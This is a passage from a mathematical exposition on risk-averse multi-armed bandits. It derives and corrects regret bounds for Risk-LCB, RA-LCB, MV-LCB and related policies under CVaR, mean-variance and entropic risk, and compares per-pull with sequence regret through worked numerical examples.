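Take a bad arm $i$ and a round $t$ after the initial pulls, and suppose that the estimates for arm $i$ and for the best arm are both within their margins of the truth. If the policy pulls arm $i$, the earlier argument for optimistic policies gives

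$$\rho_i-2w_i\;\le\;\hat\rho_i-w_i\;\le\;\hat\rho_*-w_*\;\le\;\rho_* .$$

Here $\hat\rho_i$ and $w_i$ are the estimated risk and the margin of arm $i$, and the asterisk marks the best arm. Hence

$$\Delta_i\le2w_i .$$

So while the margins hold, the policy pulls a bad arm only if twice that arm's margin is at least its gap. This condition does not depend on the best arm's margin, so it does not matter how often the policy has pulled the best arm. Overestimating the risk of a bad arm is harmless because the policy then avoids that arm, and underestimating the risk of the best arm is harmless because the policy then pulls it more.

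Substituting the formula for the margin turns this condition into a limit on the number of earlier pulls:

$$T_i(t-1)\le\frac{4L^2\sigma^2b_t^2}{\Delta_i^2}\le u_i,\qquad u_i=\frac{4L^2\sigma^2b_n^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

Each pull of arm $i$ raises its count by one, so the policy can pull the arm at most $u_i+1$ times, including the initial pull, while the arm's count before the pull is at most $u_i$. Any further pull must occur in a round where a margin fails.

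Since $b_n^2$ grows like $\ln n$, the number of pulls is of order $L^2\sigma^2\ln n/\Delta_i^2$. Halving the gap quadruples this number because the margin shrinks as the inverse square root of the sample size.

### The failure term

The remaining step is to bound the expected number of rounds in which a margin fails. As before, the bound has to cover every possible sample size, because the number of pulls depends on the losses. This is enough because we can treat each arm's losses as a list drawn in advance, with the $m$-th pull revealing the $m$-th entry. The policy's estimate in round $t$ is then one of at most $t-1$ estimates, each with a fixed sample size.

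For each sample size, the probability that the margin fails in round $t$ is at most $8/t^4$. (For samples smaller than about $4\ln t$, where the quoted concentration bound does not apply, the direct calculation with sub-Gaussian tails gives a far smaller probability.) Adding these probabilities over the possible sample sizes of both arms gives a total below $16/t^3$. With at least two arms, the policy first uses its index in round 3 or later, so the expected number of failures is at most

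$$\sum_{t=3}^{\infty}\frac{16}{t^3}\approx1.23 .$$

Hence $\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]\le u_i+2.3$. Multiplying by $\Delta_i$ and summing over the bad arms gives

$$R_n\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\Big(\frac{4L^2\sigma^2b_n^2}{\Delta_i}+2.3\,\Delta_i\Big),$$

which is slightly stronger than the printed theorem.

The 28 in the theorem probably comes from the way Auer and colleagues count failures. They sum over all pairs of sample sizes for the two arms, up to $t^2$ pairs. With a failure probability of $8/t^4$ for each arm, that sum is $16\sum_t1/t^2\approx26.3$, and adding the initial pull gives 27.3. Neither way of counting produces the extra factor $K$, which appears to be unnecessary. It makes the theorem weaker but not wrong, and the term containing it is tiny compared with the other one.

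The proof by Prashanth and Bhat has a slip that matters more. Their margin contains $1/\sqrt c$, where $c$ is the constant in the exponent of the Wasserstein bound, so the pull count should contain $1/c$. They lose this factor when they solve for the number of pulls. The corrected bound for CVaR has the leading term

$$\frac{16\ln(Cn)}{c\,(1-\alpha)^2\Delta_i}.$$

Since they give no values for $C$ and $c$, their result establishes how regret grows but cannot give a number for any particular problem.

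Zimin and colleagues instead fix the horizon $n$ in advance and require the estimates for all arms and all sample sizes to stay within their margins. With their margins this happens with probability at least $1-4K/n$, and the bound on the pull count then needs no failure term. Their regret bound therefore holds in almost every run, whereas the theorem for Risk-LCB bounds only the expected regret. In the remaining runs the regret is at most $n$ times the largest gap, so these runs add at most $4K$ times that gap to the expected regret. The user has to know the horizon, which Risk-LCB does not require because its margin depends on the current round $t$.

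### The same proof with a narrower margin

The argument uses only two facts about the margin: how fast it shrinks, and how rarely it fails. It therefore works equally well for the margin from the DKW inequality, which is much narrower when losses are bounded. With $\delta=t^{-4}$ that margin is $L\sqrt{\ln(2t^4)/(2m)}$, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant under the supremum distance. The condition $\Delta_i\le2w_i$ gives at most $2L^2\ln(2n^4)/\Delta_i^2$ earlier pulls, and the failure sum is about 0.15. So

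$$R_n\le\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\Big(\frac{2L^2\ln(2n^4)}{\Delta_i}+1.2\,\Delta_i\Big).$$

Because $2\ln(2n^4)=8\ln n+1.39$, the leading term is $8L^2\ln n/\Delta_i$. For the mean of losses in $[0,1]$, $L=1$, so this term matches the leading term of the UCB1 bound. Estimating the whole distribution instead of the average therefore barely weakens the guarantee.

The DKW bound even compares well with the bound for a method designed for a narrower class of measures. Zimin and colleagues consider risk measures that are functions of the mean and the variance, and estimate those two numbers directly. If the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the mean and variance together, their leading term is $144L^2\ln n/\Delta_i$. For the mean plus the variance, $L=1$, so this term is $144\ln n/\Delta_i$. The supremum-distance constant of the same measure is 2, so the DKW bound gives $32\ln n/\Delta_i$.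 Zimin and colleagues say they did not try to optimise their constants.

For CVaR, $L=1/(1-\alpha)$ when losses lie in $[0,1]$, so the level $\alpha$ affects the bound through both $L$ and the gap. The table shows both effects for arms A and B. Multiplying the last two columns by $8\ln n$ gives approximately the bounds on the number of wrong pulls and the regret.

| $\alpha$ | Less risky arm | Gap $\Delta$ | $L$ | $L^2/\Delta^2$ | $L^2/\Delta$ |
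|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.10 | 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | tie | 0 | 2 | – | – |
| 0.6 | B | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 0.8 | B | 0.30 | 5 | 278 | 83 |
| 0.9 | B | 0.80 | 10 | 156 | 125 |
| 0.95 | B | 0.80 | 20 | 625 | 500 |

More risk aversion can make the guarantee better or worse. Between $\alpha=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.8$, the gap grows faster than $L$, so the bounds on wrong pulls and regret both fall. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the bound on wrong pulls falls again, but each wrong pull adds more regret, so the bound on regret rises. Beyond 0.9, the gap stays at 0.8 while $L$ increases, so both bounds rise. These are upper bounds for one kind of policy, so they don't establish whether a higher $\alpha$ must increase regret for every policy.

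### A bound without gaps

The bounds so far have the gap in the denominator, so they become useless when two arms are nearly tied. At $\alpha=0.51$, arm B is better than arm A by only about 0.004. Over a million pulls, the DKW bound on the regret is about 114,000, but always pulling the worse arm would give a regret of only about 4,100. A small gap makes the better arm hard to find, but it also means that each pull of the worse arm adds little regret.

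To use both facts, choose a threshold $\lambda>0$ and split the arms by their gaps. The policy makes $n$ pulls in total, so arms with gaps of at most $\lambda$ contribute at most $n\lambda$ to the regret. For each arm with a larger gap, the bound from the proof gives at most $4L^2\sigma^2b_n^2/\lambda+2.3\Delta_i$. Therefore

$$R_n\le n\lambda+\frac{4KL^2\sigma^2b_n^2}{\lambda}+2.3\sum_i\Delta_i .$$

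A larger $\lambda$ raises the first term and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $\lambda=2L\sigma b_n\sqrt{K/n}$, which gives

$$R_n\le4L\sigma b_n\sqrt{Kn}+2.3\sum_i\Delta_i .$$

This bound grows like $\sqrt{Kn\ln n}$ whatever the gaps are, so the average regret per pull tends to zero at a rate that does not depend on them. The policy does not require a value for $\lambda$, which appears only in the analysis.

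Prashanth and Bhat use the same split, but their printed threshold lacks the factor $1/\sqrt n$. With the printed value, $n\lambda$ would grow faster than $n$, making the bound useless. For their uncorrected pull count, the threshold should be $4\sqrt{K\ln(Cn)/n}/(1-\alpha)$, which gives the bound they state. Restoring the missing constant $c$ multiplies the leading term by $1/\sqrt c$.

Tan and colleagues print a gap-free bound with half the leading constant:

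$$R_n\le\Big(2L\sigma b_n+6\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)\sqrt{Kn}.$$

The split does not give this, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality does. Write each term $\Delta_i\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]$ as the product of $\Delta_i\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}$ and $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}$. Then

$$R_n\le\sqrt{\sum_i\Delta_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]}\;\sqrt{\sum_i\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]} .$$

The expected pull counts add up to $n$, so the second factor is at most $\sqrt n$. The pull count from the proof shows that each term in the first sum is at most $4L^2\sigma^2b_n^2+2.3\Delta_i^2$. Hence

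$$R_n\le2L\sigma b_n\sqrt{Kn}+\sqrt{2.3\,n\sum_i\Delta_i^2} .$$

Replacing 2.3 with the theorem's $28K$ and rounding up gives the 6 in the printed version. The term with the gaps now grows like $\sqrt n$, while the split keeps it constant. However, the leading term is so much larger that Cauchy–Schwarz gives the better bound overall.

### Putting numbers in

For arms A and B at $\alpha=0.8$, the losses lie in $[0,1]$, so $\sigma=1/2$, $L=5$ and $\Delta=0.3$. The leading term of the Risk-LCB theorem is then

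$$\frac{4\times25\times\tfrac14}{0.3}\,b_n^2\approx83.3\,b_n^2 .$$

A policy that always pulls the wrong arm has regret $0.3n$, so a bound above $0.3n$ gives no information. The Risk-LCB bound drops below $0.3n$ only after about 153 million pulls, when both are about 46 million. The bound for the DKW margin drops below it after about 22,700 pulls.

| Pulls | Always the wrong arm | Risk-LCB bound | DKW bound |
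|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 3,000 | 37.6 million | 6,300 |
| $10^6$ | 300,000 | 41.8 million | 9,300 |
| $10^8$ | 30 million | 45.4 million | 12,400 |
| $10^{10}$ | 3 billion | 48.8 million | 15,500 |

The Risk-LCB bound is nearly flat across the table because the constant 512 dominates $b_n$. The logarithmic term exceeds this constant only when $e\ln n > 256$, at around $10^{41}$ pulls. The bound is logarithmic, but at any horizon a policy could reach, it is closer to a very large constant.

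The gap-free bounds show the same contrast. With two arms, $L=5$ and losses in $[0,1]$, no gap exceeds 1, so the regret is at most $n$. The Cauchy–Schwarz version for Risk-LCB falls below $n$ after about 27 million pulls, compared with about 3,500 for the corresponding bound with the DKW margin.

The large constants increase Risk-LCB's actual regret as well as the bound, because they are in the margin that the policy uses to choose arms. Once the estimates are accurate, the policy keeps the two indices approximately equal, so the difference between the margins stays close to the gap. In the example, about 44 per cent of the first million pulls still go to the worse arm, for a regret of about 132,000. In the long run, the worse arm receives about $L^2\sigma^2b_n^2/\Delta^2$ pulls, a quarter of the number in the theorem. The same calculation for the DKW margin gives about 6,600 pulls of the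 worse arm in the first million, and a regret of about 2,000.

An experiment in Chang (2026), *Asymptotic Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Risk-Averse Bandits with Sub-Gaussian Rewards*, is consistent with this. It compared Risk-LCB with a policy based on Thompson sampling, which randomly reweights each arm's past outcomes and picks the arm with the best resulting risk. The test used two arms with beta-distributed rewards, CVaR at level 0.75, and 200 runs of 10,000 pulls each. Risk-LCB explored far more than the other policy. Chang attributes this to a guarantee of order $\ln^2n$, but the guarantee is of order $\ln n$ because the logarithm in $b_n$ is under a square root.

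The constants are enough to explain this. With the printed margin, $L=4$, $\sigma=1/2$ and a gap of 0.3, Risk-LCB would split 10,000 pulls between two arms into about 4,920 and 5,080. Its regret would then grow almost linearly with the horizon, so the experiment could not distinguish $\ln n$ from $\ln^2 n$. The choice of $L$ may also have put Risk-LCB at a disadvantage, because Chang's formula at level 0.75 averages the worst three quarters of rewards. $L=4/3$ is enough for that average, while $L=4$ is correct for the worst quarter.

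Even the DKW bound is weak when the losses that matter are rare and large. In the medical example at $\alpha=0.95$, the CVaR is three days for treatment A and 30 days for treatment B, so the gap is 27 days. If the policy uses only the fact that illness lasts between one and 30 days, then $L=29\times20=580$ days. The bound then gives no information until the trial has treated about 40,000 patients, although the gap is close to the largest possible.

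Despite such numbers, the theorem guarantees that Risk-LCB will not settle on a bad arm, for any Lipschitz risk measure and any sub-Gaussian losses, however close the arms are. The greedy rule and MARAB can both do so, and their regret then grows in proportion to the horizon. Doubling $L$ quadruples the regret bound for Risk-LCB. Two policies with the same growth rate can still differ in regret by a factor of thousands in practice, so a user choosing between them should compare their margins.

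### What the policy has to know

The policy needs the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the sub-Gaussian parameter $\sigma$ to compute its margin. The choice of risk measure determines $L$, at least for CVaR and spectral measures under the Wasserstein distance, but $\sigma$ depends on the unknown loss distributions. Tan and colleagues contrast this with successive-rejects algorithms, which can run without either constant. These algorithms divide a fixed number of pulls into phases and drop the arm that looks worst after each phase. But they are designed to identify the best arm by the end, and their guarantees do not limit the regret along the way.

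Overstating $\sigma$ is safe but increases the regret bound, because the leading term grows with $\sigma^2$. Understating it can make the margins fail more often than the proof allows. For losses in $[0,1]$, however, the printed Risk-LCB margin is wide enough that a user could enter a tenth of the true $\sigma$, and the DKW inequality would still guarantee that the margins fail as rarely as the proof requires. The leading term would then be 100 times smaller.

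The DKW margin has no such reserve, and it needs known limits on the losses. Early data are unreliable for estimating those limits, since 20 patients may well receive treatment B without a bad reaction. The upper limit has to come from a source outside the experiment, such as a cap on the loss or medical knowledge.

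## Two definitions of regret under risk

Per-pull regret is the sum of the risk gaps of the arms a policy pulls. When the risk measure is the mean, this sum equals the expected excess in total loss. Other risk measures do not add up over pulls, so the sum can differ from the excess risk of the losses the policy incurs.

### What each definition measures

Let $\hat G_n$ be the empirical distribution of all $n$ losses, whichever arms they came from. Sequence regret is

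$$S_n=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\hat G_n)\big]-\rho_* .$$

It is an average rather than a total, so the quantity to compare it with is $R_n/n$. For the mean, the two are equal.

For CVaR, the two definitions of regret can differ even when the arms are equally good. Consider a policy that alternates between arm A (a loss of 1 with probability 0.1) and a certain loss of 0.5. At $\alpha=0.8$, both arms have a CVaR of 0.5, so the policy has no per-pull regret. But their even mixture has a CVaR of 0.625, so the policy's sequence regret is about 0.125. Mixing arms never lowers CVaR below the average of their separate CVaRs, because CVaR is a minimum of expressions that are linear in the distribution. Cassel and colleagues therefore object that summing the per-pull gaps may understate regret.

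Sampling error has the opposite effect. After five pulls of arm A, the worst fifth of the losses is just the largest one, which equals 1 with probability $1-0.9^5\approx0.41$. The expected empirical CVaR is therefore about 0.41, below the true 0.5, so a policy that pulls only the best arm can have negative sequence regret.

Per-pull regret suits a decision maker who answers for each outcome separately. For example, a patient receives one treatment, and other patients' treatments do not change that patient's risk. Sequence regret suits someone who bears all the losses, such as a fund manager whose clients dislike large daily losses. Vakili and Zhao (2016), in *Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit Problems under Mean-Variance Measure*, give the volatility of a security as the typical case. A hospital could use either definition, but if it reports the average illness of the worst-off 5 per cent of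 all its patients, it is measuring risk over the whole sequence.

Neither $R_n$ nor $S_n$ measures the risk of the total reward, which is what matters to someone saving for retirement. Sani and colleagues show how this risk differs from variation within a run, using one arm that always gives 0 and another that always gives 1. If a policy alternates between the arms, its rewards vary within each run but the total is the same in every run. If it picks one arm at random and stays with it, its rewards are constant within each run, but the total is either 0 or $n$.

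Vakili, Boukouvalas and Zhao (2019), in *Decision Variance in Risk-Averse Online Learning*, instead add up the mean-variance of each round's outcome as seen before the run begins. The variance therefore includes uncertainty about which arm the policy will choose. They recommend this measure for clinical trials, where each patient's risk matters.

| Definition | Risk it measures | Example of a user |
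|---|---|---|
| Per-pull | each outcome, given the arm chosen | doctor treating separate patients |
| Sequence | all outcomes of one run together | fund manager avoiding volatility |
| Round by round | each outcome, including uncertainty about the choice | planner assessing a trial in advance |
| Total | the sum at the end | person saving for retirement |

### The theorems for RA-LCB

Xu and colleagues use sequence regret. They prove that RA-LCB's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ for CVaR, mean-deviation and shortfall, and they contrast this with $\ln n/n$ for the mean. At a million pulls, $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ is about 270 times $\ln n/n$, ignoring constants.

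They explain the difference by splitting the regret into two parts. One is proportional to the expected number of bad pulls and shrinks like $\ln n/n$. The other is zero for the mean, but for CVaR it comes from the difference between the $\alpha$-quantile of the whole sequence, $\hat\eta$, and the best arm's quantile, $\eta^*$. Xu and colleagues bound the quantile error by a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ and give the second part the same order.

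Their bound on the quantile error depends on a lemma about a single arm. If the arm's density at its quantile is $f$, the lemma puts the sample quantile within

$$\frac{2}{f}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $n>1$. The quantile term in RA-LCB's margin rests on the same lemma, and the proof has the gap described earlier: the remainder in the expansion is only known to become negligible compared with $1/\sqrt n$ as $n$ grows.

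The lemma is false for some finite samples. Suppose an arm's median loss is 0.5 and the density there is 10, but only 0.1 per cent of losses fall in this narrow peak. The others lie below 0.1 or above 0.9 with equal probability. (With smoothed edges and a little density added between these regions, the distribution meets all the lemma's conditions.) For 100 losses and $\delta=0.05$, the lemma implies that the sample median is within 0.03 of 0.5 with probability 95 per cent. But with probability about 90 per cent, none of the 100 losses falls in the peak, and the sample median is at least 0.4 away from 0.5.

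Despite this error, the expected number of bad pulls under RA-LCB still grows at most like $\ln n$, as Xu and colleagues say. The policy's printed margin for CVaR is at least as wide as the margin from the DKW inequality once $t\ge 3\delta M/\big(2(2-\alpha)\,m(\alpha)\big)$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $m(\alpha)$ is the bound on $1/f$. From then on, the DKW inequality guarantees the error probability that the policy needs, without expanding the quantile.

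### A faster rate for CVaR

Given such pull counts, a short argument improves the rate for CVaR to $\ln n/n$. The CVaR of the sequence is a minimum over $\eta$, so inserting the fixed number $\eta^*$ can only raise it:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat G_n)\le\eta^*+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)n}\sum_{t=1}^n(X_t-\eta^*)_+ .$$

The policy chooses the arm before it observes the loss. Given that $I_t=i$, the loss $X_t$ therefore has distribution $F_i$. Taking expectations and grouping the pulls by arm gives

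$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat G_n)\big]\le\eta^*+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)n}\sum_{i=1}^K\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]\,\mathbb{E}(Y_i-\eta^*)_+ ,$$

where $Y_i$ is a loss from arm $i$. The best arm's own risk is $\rho_*=\eta^*+\mathbb{E}(Y_*-\eta^*)_+/(1-\alpha)$. Subtracting it, and using the fact that the pull counts add up to $n$, leaves

$$S_n\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^K c_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],\qquad c_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}(Y_i-\eta^*)_+-\mathbb{E}(Y_*-\eta^*)_+}{1-\alpha}.$$

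The best arm has $c_*=0$, and for losses in $[0,M]$ every $c_i$ is at most $M/(1-\alpha)$. Sequence regret is therefore at most a constant times the expected share of bad pulls. This bound holds without any assumption about densities for any policy with logarithmic pull counts, including the Risk-LCB rule of Tan and colleagues.

The original proof by Xu and colleagues gives a slower rate because it bounds the two terms of the CVaR formula separately, taking absolute values before changes in the terms can cancel. Moving $\eta$ slightly away from $\eta^*$ changes the first term by the size of the move and the average excess by almost exactly the opposite amount, because the formula reaches its minimum at $\eta^*$.

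The other two measures need separate treatment. For the entropic risk $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^X]$, their main example of shortfall, Jensen's inequality gives

$$S_n\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^K\big(e^{\Delta_i}-1\big)\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)],$$

which is again of order $\ln n/n$.

For mean-deviation, the slower rate does sometimes occur. Suppose the deviation is the standard deviation and the best arm always gives the same loss. About $\ln n$ pulls of another arm then give the sequence a variance of order $\ln n/n$, and so a standard deviation of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. If the best arm's losses vary, the same pulls raise the standard deviation by only order $\ln n/n$. So the contrast with the mean holds for some mean-deviation problems but not for CVaR.

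### Small gaps

The constant $c_i$ is never smaller than the gap, because $c_i+\rho_*$ is the CVaR formula for arm $i$ evaluated at $\eta^*$, and $\rho_i$ is the minimum of that formula. Hence $c_i\ge\rho_i-\rho_*=\Delta_i$, with equality when $\eta^*$ also minimises the formula for arm $i$, as it does in the medical example at $\alpha=0.95$. If a share $p$ of patients there receives treatment B, the worst-off 5 per cent average $3+27p$ days, so each patient given B adds exactly the gap of 27 days to the total.

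More often $c_i$ is larger, and it need not shrink with the gap. Suppose arm C always loses 0.49. At $\alpha=0.8$, its CVaR is 0.01 below arm A's, but $c_A=0.1\times0.51/0.2=0.255$. With the DKW margin and $\delta=t^{-4}$, about 37 per cent of the first million pulls still go to arm A. Per-pull regret is then only about 0.004, while the CVaR of the sequence is about 0.095 above arm C's.

Per-pull regret multiplies the number of pulls of a suboptimal arm $i$, which is of order $\ln n/\Delta_i^2$, by the gap $\Delta_i$. Sequence regret multiplies it by $c_i$ instead, which may not cancel either factor of $\Delta_i$, so the bound can be proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$. The gap-free bound for per-pull regret does not hold for sequence regret, and in the worst case the policy's sequence regret does not tend to zero.

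Entropic risk avoids this problem because its constant, $e^{\Delta_i}-1$, vanishes with the gap. If two arms have the same entropic risk, every mixture of them also has that risk, as with any elicitable measure, so switching between them adds no regret. This property doesn't affect per-pull regret, but it gives entropic risk a practical advantage over CVaR for someone who bears the outcome of the whole sequence.

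### Mean-variance and the cost of switching

The earliest results on sequence regret concern the mean-variance criterion. In terms of losses, an arm with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ has risk $\sigma_i^2+\kappa\mu_i$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more tolerance for variance. For losses in $[0,1]$, the MV-LCB policy of Sani and colleagues pulls the arm with the smallest value of

$$\hat\sigma_i^2+\kappa\hat\mu_i-(5+\kappa)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2T_i(t-1)}} .$$

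One definition of regret compares the policy's sequence of losses with $n$ losses from the best arm, most of which the policy may have observed. This regret has two sources. One is the familiar regret from pulling arms with higher risk. The other is exploration risk, the variance added by switching between arms with different means, which arises even if each arm's losses barely vary.

The variance is also a minimum, $\min_m\frac1n\sum_t(X_t-m)^2$, so the argument for CVaR works here with the best arm's mean $\mu_*$ in place of $\eta^*$. Writing $\Gamma_i=\mu_i-\mu_*$, where the asterisk marks the arm with the lowest mean-variance, it gives

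$$S_n\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^K\big(\Delta_i+\Gamma_i^2\big)\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)] .$$

The squared difference in means is the regret added by switching between arms. Vakili and Zhao derive an exact formula with the same two terms, plus corrections for the sample mean.

Sani and colleagues set $\delta=1/n^2$ and bound an approximation of the regret, called pseudo-regret. With $b=2(5+\kappa)$, the leading part of the bound is

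$$\frac{2b^2\ln n}{n}\sum_{i\ne*}\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_i}+\frac{4\Gamma_i^2}{\Delta_i^2}\Big).$$

The theorem gives $\ln n/n$, with a further term of order $\ln^2 n/n^2$, but their summary of it gives $\ln^2 n/n$. Vakili and Zhao repeat the summary's larger figure, as does *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem Under the Mean-Variance Setting* (Hu, Charpentier and colleagues, 2022).

The approximation caused the bigger loss. Sani and colleagues could only show that the true regret was within order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ of the pseudo-regret, so their guarantee for the true regret had this slower rate. Vakili and Zhao removed this loss with their exact formula and proved a rate of $\ln n/n$ for a version of the policy whose margin grows with the current round. Hu and colleagues obtain the same rate with an explicit margin for sub-Gaussian losses, and they allow the arms' losses in the same round to be dependent.

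Vakili and Zhao consider policies that, on every problem in a one-parameter family, pull every worse arm at most $n^a$ times for some $a<1$. They show that total regret, $n$ times the average, must grow at least in proportion to $\ln n$, written $\Omega(\ln n)$, so none of these policies can improve on the logarithmic rate. Each worse arm contributes in proportion to $\Delta_i+\Gamma_i^2$, so the lower bound also includes the regret from switching between arms.

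Mean-variance is harder than the mean in the worst case over all problems. Vakili and Zhao prove that total regret is then $\Omega(n^{2/3})$, compared with $\Omega(\sqrt n)$ for the mean. Suppose two arms have clearly different means but a mean-variance gap of only $\Delta$. A policy needs about $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of the apparently worse arm to find out which is better, and each pull adds a fixed amount of regret because the means differ. A policy that skips these pulls risks a regret of $n\Delta$. When $\Delta=n^{-1/3}$, both amounts of regret are of order $n^{2/3}$.

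MV-LCB does much worse on such problems. If one arm always loses 0, the other always loses 1, and the criterion is variance alone, both arms have zero risk and the policy pulls them equally often. The variance of the sequence of losses is then 1/4 regardless of the length of the run. Sani and colleagues propose a second policy, ExpExp, which explores all arms equally and then commits to the one with the lowest estimated risk. With $K(n/14)^{2/3}$ exploratory pulls, its expected pseudo-regret is at most $2K/n^{1/3}$ on every problem. For two arms and a million pulls, it explores about 3,400 times and the bound is 0.04. Sani and colleagues left open whether this rate could be improved, and Vakili and Zhao's lower bound shows that $n^{-1/3}$ is the best possible worst-case rate per pull.

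The same calculation applies to CVaR. At $\alpha=0.8$, take a certain loss of 0.5 and a second arm that loses 1 with probability either $0.1+\varepsilon$ or $0.1-\varepsilon$. Learning which probability is correct takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ pulls of the second arm. If the probability is higher, each of these pulls adds about 0.25 to $nS_n$. If it is lower, never switching to the second arm adds $5\varepsilon$ per pull. Setting $\varepsilon=n^{-1/3}$ again gives a worst-case average of order $n^{-1/3}$. Exploring and then committing achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, so a user who bears the total loss over the sequence and expects near-ties between arms has reason to prefer it to a lower-confidence-bound rule.

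Vakili and colleagues prove that, under their round-by-round definition, worst-case total regret grows in proportion to $n$, even if the learner commits early or sees every arm's outcome in every round. A policy that responds to data must switch from usually choosing one arm to usually choosing the other as their risks change. For some pair of nearly tied arms, it therefore chooses each with probability close to one half, and if the arms' means differ, this randomness adds variance in each round.

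### Is the best arm the right benchmark?

All these bounds compare a policy with a single arm, but someone who knew every distribution might do better by switching arms. Vakili and Zhao give an example with two pulls and $\kappa=1$. Arm 1 has normal losses with mean 0 and variance 1, and arm 2 has normal losses with mean −1 and variance 2.1. Arm 1 has the lower mean-variance, 1 against 1.1, and pulling it twice gives a total of 1. Pulling arm 1 first and switching to arm 2 if the first loss is −0.5 or lower gives a total of about 0.66, because after a low first loss, arm 2's next loss is likely to be closer to it than arm 1's.

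For fixed arms with a unique best arm, Vakili and Zhao show that the best policy's total advantage over the best arm is at most a constant that does not depend on the horizon. Measuring regret against the best arm instead of the best policy therefore leaves the $\ln n/n$ rate unchanged.

Cassel and colleagues give general conditions under which always pulling one arm is the best policy in the long run. Each arm's empirical distribution must converge to the true one, the risk measure must be continuous on mixtures of the arms, and no mixture may have lower risk than the best arm. CVaR meets the last condition for any set of arms, and Cassel and colleagues say they could not find an interesting measure that violates it.

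Under the mean plus half the mean absolute deviation, which is a coherent risk measure, a mixture of two arms can be less risky than either arm. For example, if one arm loses 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another loses 5 with probability 0.9 and 18 with probability 0.1, their risks are 7.5 and 7.47, but an even mixture has a risk of about 7.36. A policy that alternates between the arms therefore keeps its risk below that of either arm indefinitely, and its sequence regret stays negative. Xu and colleagues include this measure in their analysis, so their statement that minimising sequence regret leads to the least risky arm is not true in general. Coherent measures reward diversification across losses that occur together, but coherence does not directly constrain the risk of a mixture, in which only one of the losses occurs.

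Cassel and colleagues compare a policy with the best possible policy for the same finite horizon. Their average regret for CVaR is of order $\ln n/n$ if the arms and their mixtures have enough density around the relevant quantile, and of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$ otherwise. They support the need for the density condition by simulating a single arm that doesn't meet it. The difference between the CVaR of the arm's observed losses and its true CVaR shrinks only like $1/\sqrt n$.

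With one arm, however, every policy is the same and regret is zero, so the simulation measures a sampling error that the policy and its benchmark share. With several arms, one can remove this error by replacing each loss from a bad arm with the next unused loss from the best arm. If there were $N$ bad pulls, this changes the empirical distribution function by at most $N/n$ at any point, and therefore changes the CVaR of losses in $[0,M]$ by at most $MN/((1-\alpha)n)$. A policy that pulls bad arms only a logarithmic number of times thus has regret of order $\ln n/n$ relative to $n$ losses from the best arm, with or without the density condition. The slower rate can matter only if some policy that switches between arms beats the best arm by more than that.

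### Results that hold in a single run

Expected regret can be small even if some runs go badly, so a bound on it is poorly suited to someone averse to risk. Maillard therefore bounds the regret of the RA-UCB policy with high probability. He calls the criterion coherent, but according to Cassel and colleagues it is entropic risk, which is not coherent because it is not positively homogeneous. Later papers disagree about which definition of regret this work uses. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* lists it among those that measure the whole sequence, while Vakili and colleagues say that it measures the randomness of each outcome given the arm. The choice matters less for entropic risk than for CVaR, because under entropic risk both definitions add little regret for pulling a nearly tied arm.

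High-probability guarantees are easier to obtain when the horizon is known. In *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, Salomon and Audibert study how far regret deviates from its mean and cite a policy for a known horizon whose bound holds with probability at least $1-1/n$. Sani and colleagues report Salomon and Audibert's result that no policy can combine a small expected regret with exponentially small probabilities of large regret if it does not know the horizon.

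Sequence risk also varies between runs because of sampling noise, which no policy can remove. In 10,000 pulls of arm A alone, the empirical CVaR at $\alpha=0.8$ has a standard deviation of 0.015, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The $\ln n/n$ rate describes the expected loss from learning, but the CVaR of a single run can differ from the best arm's true CVaR by order $1/\sqrt n$, even if the policy never pulls a bad arm.

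## How risk aversion changes the cost of exploration

A policy that minimises CVaR with a small tail fraction $\tau$ must learn about losses it seldom observes. At $\tau=0.05$, only one loss in 20 is in the tail. More risk aversion should therefore require more exploration, but the Lipschitz bounds overstate how much more. Losses in this section lie in $[0,1]$ unless stated otherwise, and regret means per-pull regret.

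### The Lipschitz answer and the minimax answer

CVaR at level $\tau$ has Lipschitz constant $L=1/\tau$, and the upper bound on the number of times a bad arm is pulled grows like $L^2\ln n/\Delta^2$. If the gap $\Delta$ is held fixed, halving $\tau$ quadruples this bound. It doubles the gap-free upper bound on regret, which grows like $\sqrt{Kn\ln n}/\tau$. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't show that the extra exploration is necessary.

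Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, asked how much regret no policy can avoid. They proved that for every $\tau<1/2$, every policy and every sufficiently long horizon, there is a problem with $K$ arms, whose losses are all 0 or 1, on which

$$R_n\ge\frac{1}{24e}\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)n}{\tau}} .$$

They also gave a policy, Bernstein-UCB, whose regret matches this lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors on every problem with losses in $[0,1]$. The minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee, therefore grows like $1/\sqrt\tau$ rather than $1/\tau$.

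The number of pulls needed differs greatly. The table gives the number needed to detect a gap of 0.1 at $\tau=0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Argument | Formula | Pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/\Delta^2$ | 100 |
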